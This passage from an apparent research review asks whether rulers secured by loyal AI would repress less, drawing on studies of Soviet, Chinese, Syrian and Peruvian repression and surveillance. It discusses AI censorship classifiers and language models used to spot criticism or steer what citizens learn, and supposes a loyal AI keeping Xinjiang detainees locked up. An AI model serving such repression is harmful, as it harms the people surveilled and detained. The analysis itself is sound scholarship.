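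In South Korea, Park Chung-hee kept his security forces divided, and his successor, Chun Doo-hwan, unified them. Greitens judges that state violence was lower under Chun, although soldiers killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju in May 1980, while Chun was taking power.

These cases can't settle the matter. Marcos faced a growing communist insurgency, which could have led to more violence whatever kind of police he had. The Soviet NKVD was a single organisation with many informers, and it carried out the Great Terror, though its regional offices competed to report more arrests. Greitens's explanation of why dictators use more violence than they need is plausible, but a ruler with unified police can still decide to kill people on a huge scale.

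If loyal AI ended the fear of coups, a ruler would no longer need rival agencies. He could use one system to identify his opponents, without agencies making extra arrests to impress him. On Greitens's account, this should mean fewer deaths, which is part of what the relaxation claim predicts. However, the less violent rulers in her theory are still afraid. They fear the public instead of other elites, so they watch people closely. In such regimes, she writes, "citizens relinquish their privacy, but less often their lives". Her theory doesn't cover rulers who fear neither group. A ruler who worried that the AI might betray him could also divide it into competing systems, which could bring back some of the old incentives.

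### The Soviet Union after Stalin

The Soviet Union became far less violent after Stalin died in March 1953, though this happened under new rulers. Within weeks they announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, mostly ordinary offenders with short sentences. They released most of the political prisoners over the next three years. By the 1960s the courts were convicting hundreds of people a year for political offences, down from tens of thousands in Stalin's last years.

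The Soviet leaders who succeeded Stalin had good reason to want protection from one another. They had watched him turn on people as senior as they were, and Vyacheslav Molotov's wife was still a prisoner when Stalin died. They arrested Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the secret police, and had him shot in December 1953. They then put the police under closer party supervision. After that, leaders who lost power struggles generally survived. When Molotov and others tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension.

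Stalin's successors probably had other motives too, including the waste and unrest in the camps. But if they relaxed repression partly to protect themselves from another Stalin, the thaw is evidence against giving one man guaranteed power. It fits the peaceful pattern in Egorov and Sonin's model, where politicians spare defeated rivals because they might later lose themselves. Soviet leaders became safer because any of them could lose power. A ruler with loyal AI wouldn't need his colleagues, and they couldn't make him agree to limit repression.

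The Soviet leaders' restraint towards one another didn't always extend to the public. In 1962 soldiers shot dead more than twenty people during a strike in Novocherkassk.

More often, the state relied on warnings. The KGB invited people who had misbehaved politically to discuss what they had done, then told them to stop, a practice known as *profilaktika*. *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior* (Nazrullaeva and Harrison, 2024) studies this practice in Soviet-ruled Lithuania, using KGB records from the late 1950s and the 1970s. It uses a statistical method that groups documents by topic to identify which behaviour interested the police.

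The KGB treated small acts of nonconformity as a first step towards serious crimes against the state and as a bad example to others. According to Harrison's *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour*, it reserved warnings for people it considered confused or misled. People it thought were acting from anti-Soviet conviction could face harsher treatment.

A warning did much less harm than a labour camp, but the KGB didn't limit warnings to people it already had reason to suspect. At first it mostly used them to manage "known risks" left over from the years when the Soviet Union imposed its rule on Lithuania. Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2025) found that by the 1970s, more of the people it warned had nothing suspicious in their backgrounds. The KGB, still interested in what people thought, blamed their behaviour on "contagious" foreign influences.

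Warnings also worked partly because the KGB could still punish people who ignored them, and because older Lithuanians remembered the deportations. Officers had time for only a limited number of these conversations. An AI system could warn everyone it overheard making a forbidden joke, and a ruler might consider these warnings merciful.

### Why rulers killed fewer people

The decline in violence is much less reassuring because all four rulers who stayed in office had first killed, imprisoned or driven out many of their opponents. A ruler with loyal AI could produce the same decline by spending his first year killing everyone he objected to. He wouldn't need to do this to stay in power, but he might still want to. *A Spanish Genocide* suggests that Franco wanted to punish people he had already defeated.

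Foreign pressure would probably have less effect on a ruler made secure by loyal AI. Kádár wanted his government to be accepted abroad, and Pinochet wanted to improve his image. If AI supplied a ruler's wealth and weapons, other countries would have little to offer or withhold. They might still restrain him if they had comparable AI, but he would then have a foreign threat to worry about.

Kádár raised living standards because he wanted support from people whose work and cooperation he needed. A ruler whose machines did the work would lose such economic reasons for restraint, including the need for engineers and managers who aren't too frightened to do their jobs well.

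A change of leader ended the worst of Soviet repression, and using loyal AI to guarantee a ruler's power is meant to prevent such a change. The ruler would still die eventually, but he might use AI to choose his successor or to enforce his policies after his death. If his officials no longer held any power, they couldn't agree to treat one another better once he was gone.

Better policing, by contrast, is a cause of declining violence that AI would strengthen. Better policing helped Chiang replace mass arrests with informers and prison sentences, and with AI it could help a future ruler stop opposition with even less force. Some governments, such as Singapore's, have kept control with little open violence for decades. People in such a country would be much less likely to be killed by the state, but they could remain just as unable to change their government.

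The remaining possible cause is that the ruler felt safe. The claim that secure rulers become less repressive depends on this cause, which is also the hardest to isolate. Pinochet's regime killed few people while opposition was weak, but we can't tell how much of this was because he felt safe and how much was because his enemies were dead or abroad. To separate the two, we would need a ruler who became safe before he had dealt with his opponents. Kádár comes closest. The Soviet army defeated the armed uprising against him in about a week, but his government went on executing people for almost five years.

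## Studies of dictatorships that replaced violence with manipulation

Some recent dictators have stayed in power for years while killing far fewer people than Franco or Pinochet did, and many of them have been popular. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call these regimes informational autocracies, which survive mainly by persuading the public that the ruler is competent. If they are right, a ruler may use less violence because he has found an easier way to keep control, whether or not he feels safer.

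### Hiding incompetence from the public

Guriev and Treisman (2015) set out the theory as a formal model in *How Modern Dictators Survive*. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small elite knows which, but ordinary people have to judge from their living standards, the ruler's propaganda and whatever the elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him.

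A competent ruler has nothing to hide, and the elite doesn't want to replace him. An incompetent one can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or bribes for the elite. But this leaves less money for the public, and low living standards make people doubt him. This can work only when the economy does well, because he can then give people what a competent ruler would provide in a bad year and spend the rest on making them think he is competent but unlucky.

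Suppose, for illustration, that this leaves him 60 units to spend. He would need 100 units to make his propaganda certain to convince people, and another 100 to block every message from the elite. If he relies on censorship, he does best by spending 30 on each. His propaganda then convinces people 30 percent of the time, and he blocks the elite's warnings 30 percent of the time. He needs both to work, so he has a 9 percent chance of surviving.

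The dictator could buy the elite's silence instead. Their price rises with his spending on propaganda, because their silence helps him only if the propaganda works. If it fails, he falls whether or not they warn the public. If they want 3 units for every unit he spends on propaganda, he pays them 45, spends 15 on propaganda and survives 15 percent of the time.

In this model, spending on police would lower the ruler's odds of staying in power by taking money from methods that work better. He uses force against the public only when those methods can no longer save him, for example because people realise how much money he could be diverting and stop believing good news about him. Jailing critics also reveals that he is incompetent, since a competent ruler would have no reason to do it, and political prisoners are much harder to hide than payments to secret bank accounts.

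Guriev and Treisman (2020) argue in *A theory of informational autocracy* that rulers do better with manipulation than with open violence only once the informed elite is large enough, and that democracy follows when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, a government uses manipulation alongside repression rather than in place of it, and limits its censorship so that it can still learn when to invest in repression.

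### Fewer killings and fewer prisoners

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, compared dictators who took office in different decades. They included every leader who first came to power after 1945 and governed a non-democracy for at least five years. Using more than 950 sources, they estimated how many non-violent people each government had killed for political reasons up to 2015. They counted executions, assassinations, deaths in custody and shootings of unarmed protesters, but not deaths in two-sided fighting.

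| Share of dictators | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Accused of torturing political dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| First took power through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

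Fewer civil wars don't fully explain the decline in killings. When Guriev and Treisman left out rulers who faced civil wars or major insurgencies, and anyone who ruled for more than ten years, the share with more than 10 killings a year still fell from 61 percent for the 1970s group to 17 percent for the 2000s group. According to a review published by LSE (2023), their later book, *Spin Dictators*, reports that the share of dictators who rule mainly by manipulation rose from 13 to 53 percent between the 1970s and the 2000s. The reviewer adds that the governments of China, Iran and Saudi Arabia still rule by fear.

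Informational autocrats also talk differently from violent dictators. Guriev and Treisman counted words in speeches by seven openly violent dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. Words about violence, such as "blood" and "prison", made up 1.41 percent of the violent dictators' speeches, 0.65 percent of the democrats' and 0.51 percent of the informational autocrats'. Words about the economy made up 0.99 percent of the violent dictators' speeches, 1.87 percent of the democrats' and 2.28 percent of the informational autocrats'. Four of the seven violent dictators were Hitler, Stalin, Mussolini and Franco, so part of the gap may reflect changes over time in how politicians speak. But such changes are less likely to explain the whole gap, because the democrats included Roosevelt, Nehru and Eisenhower.

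Surveys support the idea that the public knows less than the elite. In Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017, highly educated people were more aware of censorship than their compatriots. The gap reached almost 8 percentage points where the press was less free. In authoritarian countries, highly educated people also approved of their leaders less than their compatriots did, but in established democracies they approved more.

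### Lee Kuan Yew and the students

Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, held more than 100 political prisoners early in his rule and far fewer later. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, he told China's premier, Li Peng, how he had once dealt with communist students who occupied their schools and held their teachers captive. He surrounded the schools, cut off the water and electricity, and told the parents that dysentery was about to spread. The students left. Li replied that his government was "completely inexperienced in these matters".

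Lee controlled the press in a similar way. He won over major shareholders in the newspaper companies, whose boards then censored the papers for him, and he sued journalists who still caused trouble. When Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, arrested an opposition leader under a security law, Lee scolded him for not using an ordinary criminal charge. Treisman told the American Economic Association that many autocrats sought Lee's advice.

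Most of the decline in Guriev and Treisman's data came from milder dictators replacing harsher ones. Lee changed while in office, so his case is relevant to the claim that rulers repress less when they feel secure. But he told Li that he had learned to get the same obedience with less force, and he would have had reason to do that even if he felt no safer.

### The price of Peruvian television

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept him in power partly through bribery. Montesinos filmed his meetings and demanded receipts. McMillan and Zoido's *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) uses these records to work out what he paid for each kind of support between 1998 and 2000.

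| Whom Montesinos bribed | Approximate total per month |
|---|---|
| Members of Congress, to get a majority | under $300,000 |
| Judges (a rough guess from incomplete records) | $250,000 |
| Television channels | over $3 million |

McMillan and Zoido don't think Montesinos paid television owners more than judges only because the owners were richer. He needed only some of the politicians and judges. He bought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, and three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could show the whole country what he was doing. He paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month to let him review its news programmes before they aired.

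Channel 2's previous owner, Baruch Ivcher, had said no. After his channel investigated the intelligence service in 1997, the government took away his citizenship, and with it his right to own a television station. This gave Montesinos the channel, but it also led to protests in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

Montesinos cared much less about newspapers that educated people read, and he did not bribe one small cable channel, Channel N. In September 2000 the channel repeatedly showed a tape of him paying a congressman to change sides. Other channels followed, and the government collapsed.

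This fits the theory well, because educated people could read criticism for years without much danger to the regime. But Fujimori's government also used violence. It crushed the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, and Montesinos organised death squads. Later, when an aide suggested threatening a television owner with death, Montesinos told him to remember Pinochet's problems and said, "We will not be so clumsy."

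### Doubts about the decline

Guriev and Treisman looked only at dictators who lasted at least five years. If violent rulers now fall sooner than they used to, more of them will drop out of the data, making dictators as a group look less violent. Guriev and Treisman also exclude deaths in two-sided fighting, so a ruler can fight a brutal war against separatists and still have a low death count. They classify Vladimir Putin as an informational autocrat, even though his government fought the war in Chechnya that Zhukov studied.

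The counts of victims are also uncertain, as a University of Birmingham review of *Spin Dictators* points out, though the reviewer finds the book's overall argument convincing. Guriev and Treisman reply that human rights monitoring has improved, so if anything the true decline is larger than it looks. This is a good answer for massacres but a less convincing one for political prisoners, because on their own theory modern dictators disguise repression by charging opponents with embezzlement or disrupting traffic. They claim only that their data can separate a ruler who kills thousands of people a year from one who kills a handful.

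Guriev and Treisman accept that manipulation isn't new, since Hitler and Stalin both used propaganda heavily. But they argue that the older dictators wanted to change what people valued, while the newer ones only want to be seen as governing well. A ruler with this more modest aim has less reason to punish people for their private beliefs, but he still has to silence those who can show that he governs badly.

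### Russia's return to fear

Even before 2022, Putin used some force to support his propaganda. Schulze and Zakharov, in *Political cycles of media repression*, found that harassment of journalists in Russia followed the local election calendar. Between elections the authorities eased off, which let the media recover some credibility. Survey data suggested that the harassment greatly reduced the threat of protest.

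Putin then invaded Ukraine in February 2022, expecting a quick victory like the one in Crimea in 2014. Guriev wrote in Project Syndicate that when Putin realised his mistake, he gave up the new model completely and went back to fear, comprehensive censorship and crude repression. In Meduza's *Putin's 'fear dictatorship'* (2023), Treisman agreed that Russia had become a dictatorship based on fear, though he thought some manipulation remained. Putin was still promising that the 2024 election would meet democratic standards.

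Treisman thinks rulers usually switch from manipulation to open repression when they stop believing that manipulation works, and that Putin had lost faith in his earlier methods. Putin relied less on political advisers and liberal economists and more on the intelligence services, who knew how to intimidate people. By then he had dominated Russian politics for more than twenty years. He increased repression when he thought he needed it, which supports the view that his use of it was largely instrumental. It also means that his earlier restraint did not show that he had come to dislike repression.

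Guriev and Treisman had allowed for such reversals, citing Turkey after the failed 2016 coup as a possible case. But their data on killings stop in 2015, so they can't show whether the worldwide decline has continued. Even with newer figures, their method would be slow to show a change like Putin's, because it averages killings over a ruler's whole time in office. An article on VoxEU warned that if Putin won his war, many other dictators might return to violence.

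### Whether a secure ruler would bother to persuade

These studies describe rulers who became less violent but still wanted power just as much. Khalilzada's review, *Spin Dictators*, quotes the book as saying that old and new dictators share one central goal, to "monopolize political power". In Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators* (2023), Guriev called the fall in killings and imprisonment "really good" but insisted that these rulers are still dictators.

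Many of these dictators' reasons for avoiding violence would matter less to a ruler with loyal AI. Violence can lead educated workers to emigrate and investors to take their money out, and soldiers may refuse to shoot. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protests, each of which killed more than 25 people. The violence led more people to mobilise in 30 percent of the crackdowns and led members of the security forces to defect in 17 percent.

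Violent rulers also have more to fear when they leave office. Among dictators who stepped down or fell between 1946 and 2013, the chance of exile, prison or death within a year was 36 percent for those with no recorded political killings and 86 percent for those with more than 10,000 a year. Guriev and Treisman don't claim that the killings caused the difference, but it gives violent rulers good reason to fear punishment. Larcom and colleagues modelled that fear, which rulers would lose if their power were guaranteed.

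A ruler chooses between force and persuasion by comparing how much he would lose from each. Suppose he would lose 100 units by crushing a protest movement, mostly through lost investment and disloyal troops, and 40 by winning people over. He would choose persuasion. If AI reduced these losses to 5 and 10, he would choose force, even though the loss from persuasion had also fallen sharply.

Cheaper propaganda wouldn't necessarily mean more freedom either. In the earlier example, the ruler bought the elite's silence and survived 15 percent of the time. If AI halves the price of convincing propaganda, the elite's warnings become more valuable, and they demand 6 units to stay silent for each unit he spends on propaganda. He now does better by censoring them, and survives 18 percent of the time. If AI let any ruler produce convincing propaganda for almost nothing, a rational public would stop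 believing it, knowing that an incompetent ruler could produce it as easily as a competent one. The ruler might then have to use force. Real people may be easier to fool than the public in the model. Treisman thinks many Russians cling to comforting illusions because it is hard to accept that terrible things are happening.

Guriev and Treisman assume that no ruler can afford enough police to make revolt hopeless. If he could, they argue, he would always do so and use no other method, because the public would never have a reason to try to replace him. Loyal AI could put a ruler in that position. He would then stop paying for propaganda, bribes and censorship, and people could say openly that he was incompetent, but armed machines would still stop them from removing him.

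This freedom to complain depends on the model's assumption that the ruler wants only to stay in office. A ruler who wanted admiration would continue the propaganda, and one who hated criticism would keep censoring. We can't learn how common such rulers are from the record of informational autocrats, because they all needed to be popular, which gave them a practical reason to court the public whether or not they enjoyed it.

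## Field evidence on digital surveillance and repression

The rulers Guriev and Treisman studied killed fewer people partly because they had found easier ways to keep control. Digital surveillance is another such way, and governments in China, Syria and elsewhere adopted it while already in power, so we can see how they used it. Better information might make a ruler gentler, because he can leave harmless people alone, or harsher, because he can find more people to punish.

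### Xinjiang before the camps

Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, is home to about 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in July 2009, by the government's count. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in the southwestern city of Kunming, and the government blamed Xinjiang separatists. Two months later a bombing at an Urumqi market killed 39. In speeches that year, later leaked to the New York Times, Xi Jinping warned that Uyghurs who had fought in Syria and Afghanistan could return and attack at any time.

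According to *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (Greitens, Lee and Yazici, 2020), the Communist Party changed its strategy in early 2017, greatly expanding collective detention and ideological re-education and putting pressure on Uyghurs abroad. *Sheena Greitens on Understanding China's Policies in Xinjiang* (Panda, 2020) puts the number of people interned at 1 to 3 million.

### How the police platform flagged people

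The authorities in Xinjiang collected residents' biometric data, locations and data usage, and ran cameras with facial recognition (Byman and Saber 2019). A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined much of this information. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and published an analysis of its code in 2019. When the platform detected something it was programmed to treat as suspicious, it alerted a local official, who had to investigate and report back. People could come under suspicion for using a phone registered to someone else, using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or having WhatsApp.

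According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training and placed another 706 under criminal detention, so about two thirds of those flagged lost their freedom.

Human Rights Watch also studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. The list gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of them. Gregory and colleagues predicted that accurate identification would spare innocent people, but they assumed the ruler wanted to catch only people who would join a revolt. If he treats anyone with WhatsApp as a suspect, a perfectly accurate system will identify all of them, including those who would never revolt.

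Leaked police records from Konasheher county, published in 2022, indicate that more than 12 percent of its adults were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. The same leak includes orders to shoot people who tried to escape.

The UN human rights office published its own assessment that August, based on official documents and interviews with 40 people who had first-hand knowledge. The office found large-scale arbitrary detention between at least 2017 and 2019 and credible allegations of torture, and concluded that the abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. It couldn't confirm how many people the authorities had detained in total.

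### Fear of militants or forced assimilation

Greitens and colleagues think the change in 2017 probably happened because Chinese leaders had come to believe that Uyghurs were involved with Islamist militants in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and that this made China more vulnerable to terrorism. Xi's speeches support this account. In a shorter article for Lawfare, *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang*, Greitens and colleagues argue that the United States must take these security concerns seriously to make progress on human rights in Xinjiang.

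According to New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China's Preventive Counterterrorism in Xinjiang*, China's government similarly says that it detects early signs of radicalisation and educates people before they attack anyone. The report warns against dismissing this explanation as an excuse made up afterwards, because the doctrine shows how ambitious the party is.

Made in China Journal's *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020) objects that the concept we use determines which facts seem relevant. If we call the policy counterterrorism, we will ask whether the police chose their targets badly. The article raises the possibility that the state is destroying an indigenous people under the guise of counterterrorism.

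Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half, from about 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, and the UN human rights office linked the fall to coercive birth control. This fits forced assimilation better than preventing attacks, since fewer births do nothing to stop an attack in the next few years. But a government can believe both that Uyghurs are dangerous now and that they will stay dangerous until they become more like other Chinese people. In that case, fear was a reason for assimilating them.

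Neither account involves a serious danger to Xi's position, which matters for the relaxation claim. Uyghurs are less than 1 percent of China's population, and militants could kill people but had no prospect of overthrowing the party. Xi also had less to fear from insiders than in 2012, and in March 2018 the legislature removed the limit on his terms as president. Yet the state was detaining far more people than it had in 2012.

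In December 2019 the regional governor announced that everyone in the training centres had graduated. By then the courts had sent many people to ordinary prisons. Human Rights Watch found that sentences of more than five years had risen from about 11 percent of the total before 2017 to 87 percent in 2017. Anyone serving a full ten-year sentence imposed that year will still be in prison in 2026. The UN human rights office said in August 2024 that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in force, and in January 2026 UN experts were still citing reports of state-imposed forced labour among Uyghurs. Prison has therefore partly replaced detention in camps, and the controls on people outside remain.

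### When better information means more arrests

Xinjiang is an extreme case, so it helps to look at what surveillance did in the rest of China. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) describes two groups that every dictator faces, radicals who might organise a protest and a larger number of moderates who might join one. If the ruler knows who the radicals are, he can arrest them. Otherwise, he can keep the moderates at home by giving everyone benefits such as better welfare.

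Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town has 10 radicals, each arrest costs the ruler 5 units of his budget, and a new clinic that would satisfy the moderates costs 100. He chooses whichever policy is cheaper. If he chooses arrests, he has to keep arresting people until he has caught all 10 radicals.

| Share of arrests that catch a radical | Arrests needed | Price of arrests | What he does | Innocent people jailed |
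|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 50 | 250 | Builds the clinic | 0 |
| Two fifths | 25 | 125 | Builds the clinic | 0 |
| Two thirds | 15 | 75 | Makes the arrests | 5 |
| All | 10 | 50 | Makes the arrests | 0 |

When the police improve from the first row to the third, nearly everyone is worse off, because the town loses its clinic and 15 people go to jail, including 5 who weren't radicals. In Xu's account, unlike Gregory and colleagues', the ruler's ignorance had protected people by making arrests a waste of money.

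Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police ministry began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police in his home area, who sent officers to stop him.

About 40 of China's prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how county spending changed in the two groups. County governments with finished systems went on to spend 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others. A more conservative estimate, which allows for the possibility that counties already spending heavily on security finished sooner, is 3.6 percent. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the same counties. That shortfall was larger than the extra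 security spending, so the counties weren't just short of money after paying for security.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. On average, each pilot county arrested about 0.1 more activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13 arrests across all counties, and the increase remained when he excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. The increase is small in absolute terms, roughly 60 more recorded arrests a year across all the pilot counties, but the database misses many cases.

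The prefectures that finished early had won awards for doing so, and they may have differed from the rest in ways Xu couldn't measure. But security spending followed much the same path in both groups before 2005. Before 2012, arrests also followed much the same path in the last wave of pilot counties as in the counties they were compared with.

County leaders in China depend on local stability for promotion, so the officials who made these choices were worried about their careers. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to stop protests, so under Xu's theory he would have no reason to arrest anyone or to build the clinic.

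### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese officials buy AI to control the public, and whether it works. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from news sources around the world, and matched them by place and date with police contracts for facial recognition.

Where unrest was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Something else, such as a local boom, could have increased both, so the study also used weather as an instrument for unrest, much as Ritter and Conrad used rain. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before unrest began, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

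It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police bought most of it for places where people were already protesting. Beraja and colleagues compared how places responded to weather that usually brings unrest. The effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher, and about half as large where AI and surveillance cameras together were one standard deviation higher.

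AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more technology and less unrest. Cameras without AI didn't reduce unrest either. However, police AI wasn't randomly assigned to places, and the estimate for AI alone is only weakly significant in some versions of the test.

These results support the view that much repression is instrumental, since officials bought more surveillance after protests. But facial recognition stays in place after the protest that prompted it ends, and the police can use it for other things. The contracts also helped the firms that won them, which produced about 10 more software products in the following two years and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest in one city could therefore make surveillance cheaper for governments that face no unrest.

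Beraja and colleagues measured unrest and purchases but not arrests, so we don't know whether the police caught the organisers or the cameras deterred people from going out. If people were deterred, the effect may not last. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that being watched makes people in China follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. A ruler who relied on deterrence would then have to keep punishing some people to deter the rest.

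### Internet access and killing in Syria

Bashar al-Assad's government used online surveillance while fighting a civil war. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that a government in this position has to choose between leaving people connected to the internet and cutting them off. If they stay connected, it can read their messages and find out whom to kill. Cutting them off makes it harder for its opponents to organise, but the government loses that information and its violence becomes less selective. She expects internet access to help the government most in areas it doesn't fully control, where it has fewer other ways to identify its enemies.

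Early figures from this research support her. Gohdes (2014) reported that about one killing in four was targeted at a particular person in governorates (Syria's main regional units) with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in those with no access. A later analysis drew on more than 65,000 lethal attacks on civilians by government forces between 2013 and 2015. Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes (2020) conclude from it, in *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression*, that the government deliberately cut access during offensives that killed people indiscriminately, and did so more often in areas the opposition held.

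The government timed the shutdowns to coincide with its offensives, so we can't infer that restoring the internet would have saved the people who died during the shutdowns. The share of killings that were targeted also doesn't measure how many people died. If two regions each have 100 killings, with 25 targeted in the first and 10 in the second, the first has more targeted killings and fewer indiscriminate ones, but the same number of deaths.

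Shutdowns also make killings harder to count. Iran's government cut the internet during protests in November 2019, and early reports missed many of the dead. Amnesty International needed six months to identify more than 304 people government forces had killed. If shutdowns hid deaths in Syria too, the true share of indiscriminate killing there may have been higher than Gohdes found.

During the Syrian war, Assad's forces killed more selectively where they had more information, but information alone did not stop them from killing.

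### Repression and the data that AI learns from

All these governments depended on people revealing information about themselves. Eddie Yang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, argues that repression makes people reveal less. He calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", after Wintrobe's earlier "Dictator's Dilemma".

Suppose a censor trains an AI to recognise criticism of the government, using posts that censors have labelled. In a less repressive country, 100 of every 1,000 posts might be openly critical, which gives the AI plenty of examples. In a more repressive one, most critics stay silent or write in hints, so there might be only 10. The AI then learns to catch the least careful critics. When a crisis suddenly leads people to write what they think, their posts include kinds of criticism that were missing from the training data.

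Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy dropped further during crises. More data didn't easily fix the problem, presumably because frightened people had written the extra posts too.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the opposite effect, a loop in which surveillance produces data, the data improve AI, and better AI makes surveillance more effective. Both effects could be real but apply to different kinds of data, since people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces or their trips to work. Repression should therefore degrade AI that detects disloyal opinions much more than AI that tracks people's movements. Xu found that by 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. He thought the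 police might already have caught most of them, or people might have learned to hide. The second explanation would fit Yang's argument.

Newer systems avoid part of the problem. Yang noted that the existence of free countries can help an autocrat's AI, because people there write openly. A large language model learns from text written all over the world, so a ruler who buys or copies one can use it to recognise sarcastic remarks about him even if nobody in his own country has dared to post one.

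But a ruler with a model that can interpret criticism still can't tell what a silent person thinks. He might use the model to guess from the person's friends, purchases and movements, but the guess would be hard to check because a loyal man and a careful opponent behave the same way. People also confide in chatbots, which could give a ruler a new source of honest opinions until they learned that he was listening.

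A ruler may not need to know what people think to control what they can find out. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a paper on how authoritarian information control carries over into what language models won't say, points out that a government needn't block forbidden information completely. Citizens' willingness to protest depends on whether they expect others to join them. A chatbot that avoided discussing whether others would protest could keep people from learning how many were angry, even if it had no information about any of them.

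### Cheaper punishment

In the example of the town and the clinic, the ruler made arrests once his police were accurate enough, but he would also do so if arrests became cheap enough. If each arrest cost 1 unit instead of 5, even the worst police could catch all 10 radicals for 50 units, half the price of the clinic. He would then jail 50 people, 40 of whom had done nothing.

Governments can also use digital records to punish opponents without imprisoning them. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, and used a simple computer program to distribute the list to officials. Xu cites research finding that after the list came out, the listed voters' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. No police force could have arrested so many people, but officials with a searchable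 list could make life harder for any of them who applied for a job.

Xu expects that a government that arrests organisers early will have to shoot at crowds less often and depend less on an army that might overthrow it. Surveillance should reduce killing for both reasons, as Greitens's history of Taiwan's informers would suggest. But the number of people the state punishes in some way could rise at the same time, as it did in the Chinese counties.

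### The people who still did the work

All of these rulers were still afraid. Assad was fighting for survival, China's county leaders feared for their careers, and Xi feared terrorism and unrest even though no rival could remove him. So this evidence cannot show whether a ruler with the same tools and no fear would use them.

The tools also needed large numbers of people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how China under Xi has combined digital surveillance with grassroots organisations. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, but a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs, presumably handling the AI's output. In Xinjiang the authorities advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016, and later sent more than a million officials to stay in local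 people's homes.

Some of these people held back. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county in southern Xinjiang, built large detention centres as his superiors wanted, but he thought that detaining so many people would damage the economy and his career. According to the documents leaked to the New York Times, he quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. The party removed and prosecuted him. A loyal AI in his position would have kept those detainees locked up.

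## Experiments on power, insecurity and aggression

Psychologists study how security affects leaders by putting one student in charge of a small group, saying either that the position is secure or that the leader could lose it, and recording how the leader treats everyone else. They assign security at random, which nobody can do with real rulers. Stalin and the Kims made themselves safer partly by killing people, so it is hard to tell how safety affected them.

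### Bosses who could lose their position

Georgesen and Harris (2006), in *Holding onto power*, randomly assigned 242 participants to be bosses or employees and studied them in pairs. Only some bosses had a secure position. The experimenters led each boss to expect that the employee would be good or bad at solving problems. Bosses who expected little gave employees less of the potential prize money, and these pairs rated the employee and the whole experience worse. The results were most negative when the boss expected little and could lose the position.

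The psychologist Jon Maner and his colleagues ran a longer series of experiments. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reported the first five, and *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) reviewed these and later ones. Leaders directed a group task and decided how to reward the members. The experimenters told some leaders that nobody could take their place. They told others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. A third set of participants worked in groups of equals. The experimenters then let slip that one member was especially good at the task.

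Participants also answered questions about how much they wanted power, such as whether they agreed with the statement "I like to give orders and get things going." The table shows what leaders who scored highly tended to do when they could lose their position.

| Decision | What would have helped the group | What these leaders chose |
|---|---|---|
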